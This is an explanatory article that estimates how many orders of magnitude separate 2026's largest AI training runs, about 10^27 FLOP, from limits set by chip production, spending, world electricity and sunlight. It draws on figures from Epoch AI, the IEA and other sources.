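# How Many Orders of Magnitude of Compute Lie Between Today's AI Training Runs and Physical Limits

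## How large are today's biggest training runs, and how is the distance to a limit measured?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The largest training runs of 2026 take about 10^27 operations, and that number has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. This growth must eventually meet a physical limit, whether in chip production, the Earth's energy supply, the heat that computation gives off, or the Sun's finite output. The distance to each limit depends on the starting point and the unit of measurement.

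The size of a training run is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, it performs. Our World in Data defines a FLOP as a single arithmetic calculation, such as one addition or one multiplication. Floating-point is the format in which computers usually store numbers that are not whole. Computing speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for one hour performs 3.6×10^18 FLOP.

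A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what text it produces from the text it is given. During training, computers run text through the model, measure how badly it predicts each next word, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A training run is the single long computation that produces the finished weights. It includes pre-training, in which the model learns to predict ordinary text, and post-training, in which developers refine the same model on chosen tasks.

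Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, calculates that if everyone on Earth performed one operation per second, 10^26 operations would take about 400 million years. At that rate, a training run of 10^27 operations would take about four billion years, slightly less than the age of the Earth.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and the distance in orders between two quantities is the base-10 logarithm of their ratio. A doubling is 0.3 orders, a fivefold increase 0.7, and a thousandfold increase 3. Orders add when factors multiply, so if chips became a hundred times more efficient and the power supply grew a thousandfold, compute would rise by 2 + 3 = 5 orders. If an estimate of today's compute is wrong by a factor of two, the starting point shifts by 0.3 orders, which matters a good deal when comparing two rival models but very little when measuring a gap of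 twenty orders.

### Estimates for the largest runs

Developers often don't publish their training compute, so most figures are estimates by outsiders. The main source is Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the computing power, hardware and data behind AI models. Its researchers estimate compute from whatever information the developer has disclosed.

Training a standard language model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition on the forward pass through the model, and in about four more operations on the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 3.6×10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI lists it at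 3.8×10^25.

When a run's total compute is secret but its hardware is known, the researchers multiply the number of chips by their speed and by the length of the run. This is how they reached 2.1×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. When a developer has disclosed neither, they infer compute from test scores. For each test, they fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute is known, then read off the compute that matches the unknown model's score. Their estimate is the median across tests. When Epoch AI checked the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. For DeepSeek-v2, the method gave 4.6×10^24 FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0×10^24. Sometimes the only clue is the training cost. Anthropic's comment that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to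 train led to an estimate between 1.1×10^25 and 1.0×10^26 FLOP, a range of nearly one order of magnitude.

Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 FLOP, according to the institute's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI puts it at 4.6×10^26 FLOP and grades that estimate as high-precision because xAI had spoken publicly about the hardware and the training time. Grok 4 followed in July 2025 at about 5×10^26 FLOP. That estimate is less certain. Epoch AI warns that it rests largely on public statements from xAI, "which are often vague".

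The public estimate for training GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations, up from 18 quintillion for GPT-1 in 2018. Both figures come from an October 2026 New York Times article, "What Are Data Centers Doing? A Mind-Boggling Amount of Math". Parekh (2026), who relays the newspaper's numbers in the technology newsletter *AI*, attributes the underlying estimates to Epoch AI's researchers.

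| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Orders below 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8×10^19 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 1.7 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6×10^26 | 0.3 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5×10^26 | 0.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | nearly 10^27 | about 0 |

Therefore, 10^27 FLOP is a fair round figure for a reference run in late 2026. There may have been a larger run, because Epoch AI can include only publicly known models, and a model usually becomes public some time after its training ends.

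### What the figure excludes

The count covers only the final run. Before that run, a developer trains many smaller models to test ideas and abandons some larger ones. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs took less than a quarter of research and development compute at each of three developers (OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai). If the same held for a 10^27 FLOP run, total research and development compute would exceed 4×10^27 FLOP, which is more than 0.6 orders of magnitude above the final run.

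The compute used in a final training run can fall while a company's spending on research compute rises. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably used less compute on GPT-5's final run than on that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because new post-training methods gave better returns on a smaller model. Over the same period, the company's spending on research compute rose from roughly $5 billion to a projected $9 billion a year. Developers can also use a large model to write training text for a small one, and nobody has settled whether the small model's total should include the compute that went into the large one.

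Compute used to run a model after release is also counted separately. By Ostrovsky's figures, a typical chatbot reply takes on the order of 10^14 operations, so 10^13 replies would use as much compute as the reference run. That is about ten thousand replies for each of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users. A popular model can plausibly use more compute after release than in training, particularly when it works as an agent and produces long outputs.

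### Checking the figure by hand

The estimate for GPT-6 Astra can be tested with a single multiplication:

compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. If 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each with a peak speed of 2.5×10^15 FLOP/s, run at 40% utilisation for 100 days (8.64×10^6 seconds), they perform 8.6×10^26 FLOP, which fits "nearly an octillion" (10^27).

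Of these inputs, only the chip count comes from people close to the run. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive put the hardware at "~100K+" of the company's Grace Blackwell systems, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the run OpenAI's first on more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that does most AI work). The article also mentions 100,000 server racks, which must be a mistake, because each rack holds 72 chips and 100,000 racks would have about twelve times the computing power of the largest AI data center known in November 2026.

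The peak speed is Nvidia's specification for 16-bit arithmetic. The 40% utilisation and the 100-day duration are assumptions, typical of large runs. The utilisation is less certain than the duration because part of the training involved generating text, and chips usually achieve a smaller share of their peak speed while generating text than while reading it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model partly to reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model writes long answers and learns from the ones that succeed.

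Varying the assumptions shows roughly how large the error could be. A run of 50 days at 30% utilisation would come to 3×10^26 FLOP. A run of 150 days at 50% utilisation, using 8-bit numbers, which double each chip's speed, would reach 3×10^27. The hand calculation therefore supports 10^27 only to within about half an order of magnitude either way. It is also only partly independent of the published estimate, since anyone estimating the run from outside would start from the same chip count.

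### Energy and efficiency

The same inputs give the energy used. Nvidia rates a Blackwell chip of this kind at up to about 1,200 watts, but a data center also powers processors, switches, cooling and transformers. Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to get the facility's power, which is consistent with Ostrovsky's statement that less than half of the electricity reaches the chips. Epoch AI also puts the average draw during training at about three quarters of the peak. Each chip then accounts for 1,200 × 2.5 × 0.75 = 2,250 watts, and 100,000 chips account for 225 megawatts. Over 100 days, that comes to 1.9×10^15 joules, or about 540 gigawatt-hours.

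Dividing 8.6×10^26 FLOP by 1.9×10^15 joules gives 4.4×10^11 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency a full 10^27 FLOP needs about 2.3×10^15 joules. In round numbers, the reference run is 10^27 FLOP and 2×10^15 joules, at 4×10^11 FLOP per joule. (Dividing the rounded figures gives 5×10^11. The difference is a tenth of an order.)

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million hours of chip time on the H100, the Nvidia generation before Blackwell, to train Grok 4, and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, including overhead for the rest of the facility. That is 1.1×10^15 joules for 5×10^26 FLOP, or 4.5×10^11 FLOP per joule. Blackwell chips do more arithmetic per watt than H100s, and the Grok 4 result matches the Blackwell figure only because the estimates imply that each H100 ran at nearly 60% of its 16-bit peak speed, which is high. At 40%, the Grok 4 result would be about 3×10^11. Either way, a recent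 large run performs a few hundred billion operations per joule.

### From a power supply to a number of operations

Energy is power multiplied by time, so the compute that any power supply can support is:

compute = power × time × FLOP per joule

with power in watts (joules per second) and time in seconds. To compare limits on equal terms, it helps to fix the time at one year, or 3.15×10^7 seconds. A limit then becomes the number of FLOP that one year of a given power supply would buy, and its distance from the present is the logarithm of that number divided by 10^27.

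At today's 4×10^11 FLOP per joule, one watt supplied for a year powers about 1.3×10^19 FLOP, most of what OpenAI needed to train GPT-1. A gigawatt, which the largest AI data centers are now approaching, would power 1.3×10^28 FLOP in a year, 1.1 orders of magnitude above the reference run. About half of that difference is due to the longer running time, since the reference run lasted only 100 days. The same calculation gives other limits when the gigawatt is replaced with the power of a national grid, the sunlight that falls on the Earth or the whole output of a star.

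Power and efficiency have separate limits, so we can estimate the distance to each in orders of magnitude and then add the two. Power depends on how much energy people can capture. Efficiency depends on chip technology and ultimately on thermodynamics, which sets a minimum amount of heat released for each bit a computer erases (Landauer's limit). The one-year run length is a convention. A ten-year run would raise every limit by one order of magnitude, though few developers would wait that long for a model.

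Estimates of efficiency vary with how it is measured. Some sources put current hardware near 10^13 FLOP per joule, about 25 times the reference run's 4×10^11, but both figures can describe the same chip. Nvidia's Blackwell reaches about 10^16 FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers, and dividing that by the chip's own 1,200 watts gives 8×10^12 FLOP per joule. Changing three measurement conventions lowers this to 4×10^11.

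| What the figure counts | FLOP/s per chip | Watts per chip | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit numbers, peak speed, chip power only | 10^16 | 1,200 | 8×10^12 |
| 8-bit numbers, peak speed, chip power only | 5×10^15 | 1,200 | 4×10^12 |
| 16-bit numbers, peak speed, chip power only | 2.5×10^15 | 1,200 | 2×10^12 |
| 16-bit numbers, 40% of peak, chip power only | 10^15 | 1,200 | 8×10^11 |
| 16-bit numbers, 40% of peak, whole facility | 10^15 | 2,250 | 4×10^11 |

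Number precision makes the largest difference, 0.6 orders of magnitude. A 4-bit operation and a 16-bit operation each count as one FLOP, but the 4-bit operation handles a quarter as many bits and takes far less circuitry. The physical work in a FLOP therefore varies, and part of the improvement in chips over the past decade has come from using lower-precision numbers. Moving from peak to achieved speed accounts for another 0.4 orders, and counting the whole facility instead of the chip alone adds 0.3. The total is 1.3 orders, or 1.4 if the starting point is rounded to 10^13.

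For a question about energy, the facility figure of 4×10^11 FLOP per joule is the right starting point, because cooling and networking draw on the same supply as the chips. The higher figure of 10^13 shows what the chips could do if developers learned to train with 4-bit numbers and kept every chip busy, so it describes progress still available without new hardware. Assuming that today's data centers achieve 10^13 FLOP per joule, and then adding future efficiency gains measured from 4×10^11, counts the same 1.4 orders of magnitude twice.

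### Growth since 2020

Training compute for the largest language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). This is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or one order about every 17 months, with a doubling every 5.2 months. An earlier Epoch AI summary gives a 90% range of 4 to 6 times a year, or 0.6 to 0.8 orders. Over the whole period, training compute has grown by a factor of about 10,000.

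Training compute has grown because developers connect more chips together, run them for longer, and buy better ones. Most of the growth comes from higher spending. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year, which leaves a factor of only about 1.4 a year for cheaper computing.

The latest runs fit this trend less well than the earlier ones. Growth of 5 times a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 leads almost exactly to Grok-3 in February 2025. By September 2026, the same trend reaches about 6×10^27 FLOP, six times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. That gap is about 0.8 orders of magnitude, or a little over a year of growth at the old pace. The turn towards post-training may explain part of it, because for a while it let developers build better models without larger runs. Epoch AI described that slowdown in September 2025 and expected it to be temporary. A larger run may also have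 taken place without a public estimate. The gap is weak evidence against a trend fitted to six years of data, because it comes from comparing individual models whose estimates are each uncertain by a factor of two or so.

The supply of hardware is another reason not to extend the line too far. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year by Epoch AI's count, or 0.4 orders of magnitude. Unless runs keep getting longer, training compute can grow faster than that only by using a larger share of the world's chips each year.

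## How far can the supply of chips stretch?

Chips are the nearest limit on the size of a training run, because a developer can only use chips that a manufacturer has already made. Analysts count the world's supply in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases the conversion on each chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, and the seventh generation of Google's AI chip, the TPU, counts as about 2.3.

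An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. (AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* rates it at about 15,800, which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by 16 bits.) At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.3×10^22 FLOP in a year.

### The world's stock of AI chips

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some of those chips were not yet installed. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running, and if it takes two, about 12 million. In a year at 40% utilisation, 16 million would perform 2.0×10^29 FLOP and 12 million would perform 1.5×10^29.

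The stock has more than doubled since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, as of November 2026. At that rate, total sales would reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Adding up yearly sales gives nearly the same number. The stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million date from that year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so 2026 should add about 33 million, for a total of 53 million. If installation takes one quarter, about 40 million would be running at the end of the year.

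Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped enough of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 to equal 2 million H100s. A year earlier, all the major chip designers together sold the equivalent of about 3.9 million H100s in a quarter, based on the sum of Epoch AI's estimates for each chip.

Forty million H100-equivalents running for a year at 40% utilisation would perform about 5×10^29 FLOP, 2.7 orders of magnitude more than the reference run. Most of that gap, 2.2 orders, comes from the number of chips. The reference run used 100,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to 250,000 H100s, and 40 million is 160 times that. The rest comes from running for a year instead of 100 days.

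Errors in the chip count change this result only slightly. Most of Epoch AI's ranges for individual chips extend by a factor of about 1.5 either side of the central estimate, or 0.2 orders of magnitude. The estimates leave out smaller designers and don't subtract retired chips, but the stock grows so fast that old chips make up little of it.

### How companies make an AI chip

An AI chip has two main ingredients, logic and memory, and a final step joins them.

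Logic circuits do the arithmetic. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC prints them onto thin silicon discs called wafers and cuts each wafer into small rectangles called dies. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. According to Epoch AI, TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic. The world's plants produced roughly 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers for the chips of 2025. Most of those wafers went into smartphones, personal computers and networking equipment.

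The memory is a kind called high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which delivers data fast enough to keep the logic busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. They stack the memory dies and ship the stacks to TSMC.

TSMC then mounts the logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries dense wiring between them. This is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). It is needed because conventional packaging can't fit enough connections into the space.

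Making and installing AI chips takes months. TSMC makes the logic about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before shipping. In early 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave then needed about three months to install new hardware, though it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year.

New chip factories take much longer. TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there at the end of 2024. By contrast, the largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A developer that decides today to build a huge data center for 2028 therefore depends mostly on chip plants that are already running or under construction.

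### Which step held back production

In 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks that year. Logic was less of a constraint because AI companies could outbid phone makers for existing capacity, whereas other buyers used little packaging or HBM that could be redirected to AI.

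Packaging was the tighter of the two at first. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025, and then about 80–85% as TSMC expanded. TSMC could package 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that capacity will reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, which would shrink the shortfall from about 20% of demand to about 10%.

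As the packaging shortage eased, memory became the bottleneck, and Epoch AI expects it to remain so through 2027. Newer chips carry much more memory, so demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rises faster than the number of chips. HBM's share of an AI chip's component costs grew from about half at the start of 2024 to about two thirds at the end of 2025. All three suppliers have effectively sold out. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the lithography machines.

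HBM also takes up a lot of factory capacity. A gigabyte of the current type can take about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary computer memory, according to Tom's Hardware. Micron expected to meet only half to two thirds of demand from key customers. Bajarin, an analyst in the same article, projected that the HBM market would grow fourfold to more than $100 billion by 2030, which is only about 1.3-fold a year over five years. The forecast is in dollars and may be too low, since Micron's own estimate of the market nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025. But if the forecast is right, memory will hold the growth of AI chips far below its recent pace.

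Advanced logic will probably be the next part to run short, as new chips such as Nvidia's Rubin move to TSMC's 3-nanometer process and add to demand for its newest plants. If AI chips used all advanced logic capacity instead of 12% of it, manufacturers could make about eight times as many, a gain of 0.9 orders of magnitude, without new plants. With computing power growing 2.5-fold a year, AI would use up that spare capacity in a little over two years if chips kept needing as much silicon per operation as they do today. If chips instead kept getting 1.6 times faster each year on the same amount of silicon, it would last nearly five years. The true figure is probably in between, because some of the past gain in speed came from making chips larger. Phone and computer makers would have to give up their supply, and memory and packaging would also have to grow eightfold.

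### Who has the chips

No single site holds more than a few percent of the world's stock of AI chips. The largest in late 2026 is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX, the owner of xAI. Epoch AI projected in June that it would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July. Epoch AI's later *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Chinese data center has 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of Colossus 2's total, which implies about 1.2 million at Colossus 2.

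The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion, in Louisiana, to hold the record in January 2028 with 3.7 million H100-equivalents. Growing from 1.1 million to 3.7 million in 18 months would mean doubling every ten months, so known construction plans fall short of the earlier pace. Other companies may still announce larger sites.

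A developer can also use chips at several sites. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and xAI 0.6 million. The DeepMind and Meta figures are the least certain, because their parent companies divide their chips between the laboratories, cloud customers and other products. DeepMind's 90% range is 1.0 to 2.5 million. Together the five had about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million then running.

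| Chips | H100-equivalents | FLOP in one year at 40% utilisation | Orders above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware of the reference run | 250,000 | 3×10^27 | 0.5 |
| Colossus 2, late 2026 | 1.2 million | 1.5×10^28 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 2.2×10^28 | 1.3 |
| Meta Hyperion, projected for January 2028 | 3.7 million | 4.7×10^28 | 1.7 |
| Five leading developers, end of 2025 | 6.1 million | 7.7×10^28 | 1.9 |
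| World, end of 2025 | 16 million | 2.0×10^29 | 2.3 |
| World, end of 2026 | 40 million | 5×10^29 | 2.7 |

A developer can't use all its chips for one training run. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve its products, and final training runs take only part of the rest.

### Why training can't outgrow chip production for long

Training compute is growing about fivefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 2.5-fold, so the largest run's share of those chips has to double every year unless runs get longer or utilisation rises. The reference run's hardware is about 0.6% of the chips running at the end of 2026. After four years of doubling, a single run would occupy about a tenth of the world's chips, which is about the share OpenAI had for all purposes at the end of 2025. After a little over seven years, it would occupy all of them.

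The leading developers have been closing this gap by taking a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. If the world total grew only 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the year to late 2026, they would have all of it in less than four years.

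In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's older data center, Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The deal gave Anthropic much more compute without adding to the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

Once the developers run out of other people's chips to rent, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. At 2.5-fold a year, each further order of magnitude takes about 30 months instead of 17. Production growth may also slow. New capacity grew about sixfold in 2023. Bogaart and colleagues report some sign of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

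### Forecasts for 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that a developer could train a model with about 2×10^29 FLOP by 2030, roughly 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. Electricity was a tighter limit than chips. The report forecast enough chips for a single run to use about 100 million H100-equivalents, which could supply 9×10^29 FLOP.

The chip forecast has held up well so far. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will reach about 1.6 billion H100-equivalents by the end of 2030, and 100 million would be 6% of that. Even if growth slowed to twofold a year, the stock would reach 640 million. The report was also right that packaging and HBM would be the scarce parts.

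The report assumed that the compute used in individual training runs would grow about fourfold a year, but from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra it grew about threefold a year. Reaching the forecast 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030 now requires 3.4-fold growth a year. If runs grow only as fast as the chip stock, the largest will use about 5×10^28 FLOP by then. The forecast is still achievable, but only if developers keep increasing their share of the world's chips for most of the decade.

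Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, projected in 2026 that the largest runs would reach about 2×10^28 FLOP by 2028. The construction plans support that figure. At 40% utilisation, Hyperion's projected 3.7 million H100-equivalents would perform 1.3×10^28 FLOP in 100 days and 1.9×10^28 in 150. For a run of this size, Meta would have to devote the entire site to it, or another developer would have to combine several sites.

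### Money

Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centers will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building at the same rate.

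There is some disagreement over whether money or production will run short first. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's expansion and concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since committed nearly $50 billion in loans: about $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and $15.2 billion for data centers at five sites.

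Most of these lenders have some protection if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom has promised to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the TPU debt, and Google gives similar support to the data center loans. Investors lent the remaining $4.5 billion for TPUs without that protection, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected portion. So lenders will accept the risk of an AI developer failing in return for higher interest, but they have done so without protection for only a small part of the total, and Broadcom and Google can't guarantee unlimited amounts.

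The Information takes the opposite view, that capital is the primary bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection of 156 gigawatts of data center demand by 2030. The total could approach $7 trillion. The article accompanies a panel with executives of three smaller cloud companies, Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. Capital may well be the tighter limit for these companies, because they have to raise money for their hardware and have no advertising or software business of Google's size to pay for it.

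Production seems to limit the industry as a whole more than money does. If money were short, chips would go unsold and the cost of renting them would fall. Instead, by May 2026, hourly rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and memory makers had sold out of HBM.

Money is likely to matter more later in the decade. AI chips get about 30% more cost-effective each year, so 2.5-fold annual growth in new compute requires spending to grow about 1.9-fold a year. The largest cloud companies have been raising their spending by about 70% a year. At 1.9-fold annual growth, spending of $1 trillion a year would reach $13 trillion after four years, more than a tenth of the world's present output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy.

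We can estimate a rough ceiling by assuming that spending rises tenfold, to about a tenth of world output, and stays there. In 2026, roughly $1 trillion buys about 33 million H100-equivalents, so $10 trillion a year would buy about 330 million. If chips last four years, the stock would level off at about 1.3 billion. In one year at 40% utilisation, those chips would perform 1.6×10^31 FLOP, 4.2 orders of magnitude above the reference run. At the present rate of progress, better chips would add about 0.1 orders of magnitude a year. At today's efficiency, the full stock would need about 1.2 terawatts of electricity.

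## How much computation could Earth's energy support?

Supplying 1.2 terawatts to AI chips would take more than a third of the electricity people now use, so energy becomes a serious limit at about the same point as money. Growth beyond that depends on how much power the Earth can supply and how much heat it can shed.

### AI's present power use

Data centers built mainly for AI used 155 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), which uses data from the International Energy Agency (IEA). That is an average of 18 gigawatts, or about 0.5% of the electricity the world generated. All data centers together used 485 TWh, or 1.5%.

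Epoch AI instead uses chip sales to estimate a power draw of about 30 gigawatts, including overhead, for all chips sold by the end of 2025. The chips would draw that much only if they all ran at full power at once. Some were not yet installed, and the stock was much smaller at the start of the year, so the estimate is compatible with a yearly average of 18 gigawatts.

Sources agree less about how fast power use is growing. Ostrovsky reports that data center power requirements have roughly doubled every year. The chip figures imply a similar rate, since computing capacity has grown about 2.6-fold a year and, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, hardware does about 40% more computation per joule each year, so power should grow about 1.9-fold a year. But IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that electricity use by AI-focused data centers grew 50% in 2025 and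 projects that it will triple by 2030, which is about 25% a year. The IEA expects shortages of chips and electrical equipment to hold back construction.

At the reference run's efficiency of 4×10^11 FLOP per joule, 155 TWh would power 2.2×10^29 FLOP, 2.3 orders of magnitude more than the reference run used. Counting the chips running at the end of 2025 gave nearly the same result, 2.0×10^29 FLOP.

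### World electricity and primary energy

The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. That is an average of 3.3 terawatts. One terawatt-hour is 3.6×10^15 joules, so a year of the world's electricity would buy:

1.03×10^20 joules × 4×10^11 FLOP per joule = 4.1×10^31 FLOP

This is 4.6 orders of magnitude above the reference run. Power plants generate about a tenth more electricity than customers use, because the plants use some themselves and some is lost on the grid. Including that extra electricity would add only 0.05 orders of magnitude.

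AI would have to share this supply with homes, factories and transport. Forethought's research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes that AI could take 10–30% of it. That would provide between 4×10^30 and 1.2×10^31 FLOP, or 3.6 to 4.1 orders of magnitude more than the reference run. Data centers of all kinds already take more than 20% of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's, according to Our World in Data. But these data centers serve customers elsewhere, so they are weak evidence that the whole world would devote as large a share.

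If AI's power use doubled every year from 18 gigawatts, it would reach 10% of present world electricity in about four years and all of it in seven and a half. If it grew 25% a year instead, it would reach those levels in 13 and 24 years. The electricity supply is also growing, but slowly. The IEA forecasts growth of 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027. At 3.8% a year, a tenfold increase would take 62 years.

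Electricity is only part of the energy people use. Primary energy also includes the fuel burned in engines, furnaces and boilers. The total exceeded 600 exajoules (6×10^20 joules) in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). The IEA's count is 655 exajoules, as Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) reports, but the difference is only 0.04 orders of magnitude. Using the lower figure:

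6×10^20 joules × 4×10^11 FLOP per joule = 2.4×10^32 FLOP

That is 5.4 orders of magnitude above the reference run, but the estimate is somewhat high because data centers run on electricity. Fossil fuels make up 86% of primary energy, and a typical power plant loses more than half of a fuel's energy as heat. If plants converted all primary energy to electricity at 40% efficiency, that electricity would support about 10^32 FLOP, or 5.0 orders above the reference run.

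Fossil fuels could not support much growth beyond this for long. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate that the world's remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium hold about 640,000 exajoules, enough for roughly a thousand years at the present rate of energy use. The Earth receives that much energy from the Sun in 43 days.

### Sunlight

The Earth intercepts a disc of sunlight with the same radius as the planet, 6,370 kilometers. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, each square meter of that disc receives about 1,360 watts, for a total of 1.7×10^17 watts. Over a year this comes to 5.5×10^24 joules, about 9,000 times the world's primary energy use:

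5.5×10^24 joules × 4×10^11 FLOP per joule = 2.2×10^36 FLOP

This is 9.3 orders of magnitude above the reference run and is the most computation that sunlight on the Earth could power with today's chips. Solar panels on the ground would power much less.

The Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc, so the average over day and night and all latitudes is 340 watts per square meter. NASA calculates that clouds and other bright surfaces reflect 29% of this, the atmosphere absorbs 23%, and the remaining 48% warms the surface. Land covers 29% of the planet. Good commercial panels convert about 22% of the light that hits them, and even an ideal cell made from a single semiconductor would convert only about a third.

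| Supply | Power (watts) | Orders above 10^27 FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|
| All sunlight meeting the Earth | 1.7×10^17 | 9.3 |
| Sunlight absorbed at the surface | 8.3×10^16 | 9.0 |
| The part absorbed on land | 2.4×10^16 | 8.5 |
| Electricity from 22% efficient panels on all land | 5.3×10^15 | 7.8 |
| The same panels on 10% of land | 5.3×10^14 | 6.8 |
| The same panels on 1% of land | 5.3×10^13 | 5.8 |
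| AI's share of that, at 10–30% | 0.5–1.6×10^13 | 4.8–5.3 |

Covering one percent of land with solar panels is more realistic than covering all of it, which would displace every farm, forest and city. The panels would cover about 1.5 million square kilometers, roughly the size of Mongolia, and supply 53 terawatts, 16 times the world's present electricity use. The solar farms would take up perhaps twice that area, since rows of panels need gaps to avoid shading each other.

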